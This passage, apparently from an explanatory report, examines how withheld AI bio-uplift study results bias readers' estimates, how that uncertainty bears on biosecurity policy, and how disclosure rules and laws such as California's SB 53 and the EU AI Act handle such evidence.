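A reader can easily count the same unpublished study twice. If two news reports describe one study differently, a reader who multiplies by 2.15 for each report gets a ratio of 4.64 and an 82% probability of uplift, instead of the 68% that comes from counting the study once.

A less obvious version of this error combines two of the calculations above and counts a silent study twice. Suppose a reader has three published nulls, searches thoroughly for other studies and finds exactly one silent study. At q = 0.3, the ratio is 0.40 × 2.15 = 0.86, which gives a probability of 46%. If the reader also applies the correction of 2.12 for studies that may be hidden, the ratio becomes 1.82 and the probability 65%, but this counts the silent study once by name and again as one of the unknown studies. If the search would have found only half of the silent studies, the reader should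 keep part of the correction (a factor of 1.45), and the right answer is 56%.

Another mistake is to treat every silence as a positive result, which means using the ratio of 6 for a published positive instead of 2.15. In the worked example, about 60% of silent studies are hidden positives and the rest are unreleased nulls. If publishers release only half of their nulls, the share of hidden positives falls to about 23%. Studies also end early because money runs out or participants leave. If 30% of announced studies never finish, regardless of what they would have found, the ratio for silence drops from 2.15 to 1.27.

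Bayes' rule requires the possible probabilities after a study, each weighted by how likely that outcome is, to average out to the probability before it. At q = 0.3, readers see a published null 74.25% of the time, a published positive 5.25% of the time and silence 20.5% of the time. Weighting the probabilities of 42%, 86% and 68% in the table for a single study by these frequencies gives the original 50%, apart from rounding. If silence raises a reader's estimate, a published result therefore has to lower it on average. Some readers break this rule by taking a published positive as proof of danger, silence as proof of a cover-up and a published null as proof that the publisher released only what was safe, so no outcome could count against their view.

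In the worked example, even with q = 0 and an average of five studies, five published nulls would lower the probability of uplift to 40%. Someone convinced of uplift could avoid lowering their estimate by assuming more hidden studies each time another null appeared. With enough hidden studies, any number of nulls would be consistent with uplift. Readers can guard against this by writing down q and the expected number of studies before they look at the results.

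Finally, publishers can announce a positive result without releasing its details. Suppose they release 30% of positives in full, announce another 50% only as a headline such as "high risk", and keep 20% private. A reader who counts only the full reports would set q at 0.3 and calculate a 46% chance of uplift from three nulls and no positives. But the reader would also have seen any headlines, so q should be 0.8 when counting results, which gives 31%. It should still be 0.3 when averaging effect sizes.

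## Making policy and setting disclosure rules when evidence is withheld

The right policy depends on the probability of uplift, the harm each policy would prevent, and each policy's drawbacks. Some policies are worthwhile at any plausible probability, so the case for them doesn't depend on whether publishers withheld alarming results. Before choosing a policy that is worthwhile only if the withheld results are alarming, a policymaker should try to see them. In the longer run, policymakers should change the rules that keep such results private.

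### When hidden results matter to a decision

In the previous section's worked example, readers had seen three null results and no positive ones. The probability of substantial uplift was 29% if publishers released positive results as often as null ones, 46% if they released 30% of positives, and 55% if they released none.

Suppose a government facing this evidence is choosing among doing nothing, requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and requiring screening while also restricting the most capable AI models to vetted users. The table gives invented total costs for each option, including harm from any attacks. The last three columns average the two possible costs, weighted by the probability of uplift.

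| Option | Cost if AI gives no uplift | Cost if AI gives substantial uplift | Expected cost at 29% | At 46% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 29.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |
| Screen DNA orders | 5 | 45 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 27.0 |
| Screen orders and restrict models | 23 | 27 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |

Screening is better than doing nothing in all three cases, and at any probability above about 8%, so the government can require it without settling the argument about selective publication. Adding the restriction is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50%, and the withheld results could put the probability above or below that threshold.

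Checking in confidence for hidden studies would help an official decide whether to restrict models. If the official found none, the probability would be 29% and screening alone would be best. If the official found one hidden positive result, the probability would rise to 71%, and restricting models would save more than 7 units compared with screening alone.

According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make DNA and RNA suppliers screen both orders and customers. Screening can also stop an attacker who never uses AI, so the case for it does not depend only on AI uplift.

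RAND took a similar approach in August 2026, when it recommended nine overlapping measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Steph Guerra, the lead author of the recommendations, believed that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The measures include tighter controls on some biological data and software. These controls could slow legitimate research, so the case for them depends more on how large the uplift is.

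### Converting uplift into expected harm

Real policymakers have to estimate the costs in such a table. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a method for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic. Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The method multiplies six estimates:

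expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
- L is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid being stopped.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the probability that a release starts an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people.
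- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. For the science graduates, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could succeed. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there is a successful release about once every 640 years, and a fifth of releases start an epidemic. (Righetti's tables label the 26% as the share who would be stopped, but the totals come out about right only if it is the share who would succeed.)

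A laboratory uplift trial mainly provides evidence about L. In Righetti's main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%. A second trial finds that AI helps them write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. With no new safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the difference at about $100 billion a year.

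Only part of that increase comes from the trial results. Changing only the science graduates' laboratory success, and keeping Righetti's other central estimates, raises the annual probability to about 0.5%, which accounts for roughly a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people would attempt an attack if they expected to succeed. Both assumptions are plausible, but an uplift trial would not measure whether more people would try.

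The death figures are medians from many simulations, but expected harm should be calculated from the average, which is higher because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities, the average is about four times the median.

Righetti's estimate for the scenario is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. Among the experts alone, it rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates first, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

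Publishing every hidden trial would therefore leave most of this uncertainty. It would do more to settle how many times AI multiplies the risk, because an error in a factor that AI does not change, such as D, changes the risk with and without AI by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio. Policymakers can trust an estimate of "about seven times the risk" more than an estimated number of deaths.

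Officials need an effect size to use the method. On Righetti's central estimates, each extra percentage point of science graduates who can do the work adds about 0.03 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic. A hidden gain of 2 percentage points would add 0.06, and a gain of 20 would add 0.6. A developer could describe either as "high risk", and an official who heard only those words couldn't tell whether to recommend a cheap safeguard or an expensive one.

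The method itself also relies on some secret evidence. Righetti's estimate for E draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and the published discussion of it is deliberately brief, though Righetti offers some decision-makers more detail on request. In a larger survey, experts and forecasters split into two camps on a closely related question, so anyone who uses the model should try several values for E.

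### Null results are not clearance, and secret results are not proof

Suppose a government had exempted chatbots from biological testing in early 2024 because of RAND's null result. Sixteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had greatly improved novices' attack plans, and released the model with stronger safeguards. The exemption would have been out of date even though the RAND study was sound.

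A regulator can still use a null result as evidence if it records which models, safeguards and kinds of user the study covered. Any clearance based on that result should lapse when a new model does clearly better than the tested ones on automated tests of the relevant skills. The regulator should also ask what size of effect the study ruled out. In the pooled analysis of the Active Site trial, the largest laboratory trial, the 95% interval for success on a typical task extended to 2.62 times the internet-only rate, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit.

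An alarming result that legislators can't examine is a poor basis for a law, because they can't tell whether it came from a controlled trial or from an expert's unsettling conversation with a chatbot. The law may also last for decades, long after the model has gone out of use.

Critics of secrecy argue that asking for a law based on evidence nobody else may see is an extraordinary request in a democracy. They say an organisation that does so must be above reproach in everything the public can check. It should make its reasoning easy to follow, state what would prove it wrong, and invite trusted opponents to work on the tests and pay them for their time. Some critics cite the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning that secret evidence tends to appear when leaders want it.

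Biosecurity researchers argue that some evidence can't be published safely, because a realistic account of how a non-expert could start an epidemic might help someone do it. They add that security laws, such as those on spying and nuclear secrets, are often based on secret information. But some concede that researchers can misread secret evidence, and that secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find.

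The reply justifies keeping some evidence secret, but doesn't show that any particular piece of secret evidence is sound. One way forward is to identify which step of an argument depends on secret evidence. For example, in an argument for making developers liable for misuse of models that anyone can download, secret evidence may bear on whether those models will soon give dangerous help. The public can debate the other steps, such as whether users can remove the safeguards and whether liability would make developers more careful.

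Legislators could ask independent reviewers, including at least one known sceptic, to examine the secret step and publish a verdict. The reviewers could report how many studies they saw, whether they had control groups and roughly how large the effects were, without describing any method. An expiry date on the law would force the legislature to look at the evidence again.

### Which findings are most worth publishing

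In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) say that the simplest disclosure rule, publishing everything, would be best if publishing had no downside. They study which results to publish when it does have one, such as using up some of the public's limited attention. In their model, the public follows a default policy unless a published study gives it reason to change. Publishing a result that leaves the policy unchanged has a downside and no immediate benefit, so the best rule is to publish results that would change the policy by enough to matter.

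Suppose a government is considering restrictions on a model and expects them to have a net benefit of −2 units. A new study estimates the net benefit with the same uncertainty as the government's own estimate, so the updated estimate is halfway between the two. If the study's estimate is 1, the updated estimate is −0.5 and the government still does nothing. If the study's estimate is 6, the updated estimate is 2, and the government introduces the restrictions and expects to gain 2 units. If publication has drawbacks equal to 1 unit, the study is worth publishing only when the updated estimate is above 1, which requires a study estimate above 4.

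This rule favours alarming results when the default is no restrictions, but it would favour reassuring ones if the government already restricted models. Norms against spreading hazardous information can therefore keep policymakers from seeing the findings they most need.

Frankel and Kasy use the same publication cost for every result, but an information hazard raises that cost for alarming results. If the hazard adds 3 units in the example, publication is justified only when the updated figure exceeds 4, which requires a study estimate above 10. It would then be right to withhold an estimate of 6 but not one of 12. A publisher that considers the hazard but ignores the value of a better policy will withhold too much.

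Frankel and Kasy prove that if publication depends in any way on a study's estimate, as it does when results are chosen by their policy value, published estimates are biased and the usual methods of inference fail. When no result is published, the public may also not realise that a study could have been withheld, and so keep their old beliefs when they should have changed them.

Precise null results are also more valuable than the basic model implies. In Frankel and Kasy's extended model, the public makes a second decision after more evidence arrives, and publishing a null result can keep it from overreacting to a noisy later study. A precise null result does this better than an imprecise one, so a null result from a study of 153 people deserves more prominence than one from a study of eight.

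*Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy, 2021) considers a publication system in which different outlets serve different functions. For uplift studies, an archive could record every result in the same format, while journals and press releases promoted the ones that ought to change policy. Readers could calculate unbiased averages from the archive. An archive entry would also attract less attention than a press release, although a determined attacker could still find it.

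### Five ways to change the disclosure rule

Each of the following reforms reduces a different bias, and a publisher could get around any of them.

| Rule | Bias it removes | Hazard that remains | How a publisher could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register every study before it starts | Hidden studies; measures chosen after seeing the data | A public entry may reveal which dangers worry researchers | Run an unregistered pilot first, or register a vague plan |
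| Promise in advance to publish the main finding and effect size | Selection by the direction of the result | Even a bare statement of success may attract attackers | Run a study too small to find anything, or stop it early |
| Use a fixed reporting template | More detail for one kind of result than another | Little, if sensitive details go only to a trusted reviewer | Leave a whole test out of the report |
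| Release every result after the same delay | Permanent withholding; faster release of reassuring results | The danger may last longer than the delay | Get extensions for alarming results only |
| Report every result to government in confidence | Officials' ignorance of hidden results | Leaks and theft | Define a test so that it falls outside the duty |

If researchers register their study plans, others can count the studies instead of guessing how many there were. The correction for withheld results depends heavily on that number. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of AI models, points researchers to existing registers in economics and psychology. If a plan is sensitive, a researcher could deposit it with a trusted institution and publish only the date and a serial number.

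Registration alone doesn't require anyone to publish. It can make selective withholding more dangerous, because attackers can also draw conclusions from a registered study whose results are never published.

A promise to publish the main finding and effect size, made before anyone knows the result, directly addresses selective publication. But even a brief statement like "AI tripled novices' success" can still be an attention hazard, since it may alert malicious actors that AI could help them.

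How much such a sentence adds depends on what attackers already believe. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. With that view so widespread, another general statement probably adds little. Naming the model and the exact task could add much more. A publisher could describe the task in general terms, delay naming the model and give the effect as a range, such as "between two and four times". It would have to treat reassuring results the same way, or readers would again have precise numbers only for those results.

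The promise to publish should also state the study's sample size, the smallest effect it can reliably detect and the conditions for stopping early. Otherwise a company could safely promise to publish the result of a study too small to detect a real effect.

Most publishers will want an exception to disclosure rules for results that are dangerous to publish. If they decide on the exception after seeing a result, its direction again affects what they publish. A funder could instead show reviewers two invented summaries before the study begins, one alarming and one reassuring, and ask them to agree on how much detail each may contain. Reviewers who would publish the reassuring version and suppress the alarming one would have to defend that choice in advance.

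The reporting template *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria on topics such as how testers scored the answers, how they got the best performance from the model and how well human experts did. A developer can omit sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the published report. The template also has developers report what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this before the tests.

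*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the template to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the template. There were seven criteria that none of the reports met, even partially, and none specified concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions.

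Missing context can make a worrying score look ordinary. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. An easier version of a test can also hide improvement between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test. On a harder version, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

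The template can only partly correct selective publication because it applies to tests that a developer chooses to report. A developer could leave out an alarming test and still score well on the others. The template's first version covers sets of questions put to models, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Even its sample text for an ideal report cites 12 unpublished internal assessments as important evidence that a fictional model does not need a higher risk rating. An independent reviewer could check such a claim, but ordinary readers would have to take it on trust.

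Delaying publication gives developers time to strengthen safeguards before an alarming result appears, but it avoids bias only if reassuring results are delayed just as long. Newer models can also make a result out of date before it is published. If publishers can get extensions only by arguing that a result is dangerous, the alarming results will again be the ones missing from the record.

A duty to report results confidentially to government would let officials act on findings too hazardous to publish, but wouldn't by itself correct the public record. Officials could help by publishing totals, such as "we received twelve studies this year, and four found substantial uplift". Readers could compare those totals with the published studies and calculate how often alarming results go unpublished. The totals would create some attention hazard, though less than separate announcements about named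 models. Governments also have interests of their own, including military ones, so an independent body should be able to audit the figures.

These rules work better together, so funders could sensibly start by paying only for registered studies whose researchers have promised to publish the effect size, with the same delay for every result. A trusted reviewer could hold the sensitive details. This policy would cover academic and nonprofit studies, but a company that pays for its own tests could ignore it unless the law required compliance.

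### Legal duties in late 2026

US federal rules did little to make developers disclose biological results. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give government agencies 30 days to review certain new models before release. According to *Five Things*, the review is voluntary and classified, and it focuses on cybersecurity and excludes biology. In September, Bettelheim and Owens still described a system of voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials, and reported growing calls for government review. A developer could therefore withhold an alarming uplift result from federal officials without violating these arrangements.

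California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to check the companies' claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, presents this approach as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

As signed in September 2025, SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. They may redact published material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns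 allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

In California, an uplift trial that informed a release decision should therefore appear in the public record in some form. But the law requires a summary, which need not include an effect size, and developers can much more easily cite public safety to redact an alarming result than a reassuring one. The duty to publish results also does not apply to models that the developer never releases, or to studies by independent organisations such as RAND and Active Site.

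Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 also did not cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The law also protects some whistleblowers, since an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company has withheld a result. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares these laws with California's.

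The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including their assessment of chemical and biological risks. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. European officials should therefore see both alarming and reassuring results, but the public may not see either in detail. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out.

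Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to publish how many uplift studies it has started and how many it has reported. Requiring both numbers would let readers see how many studies are missing without revealing hazardous details.
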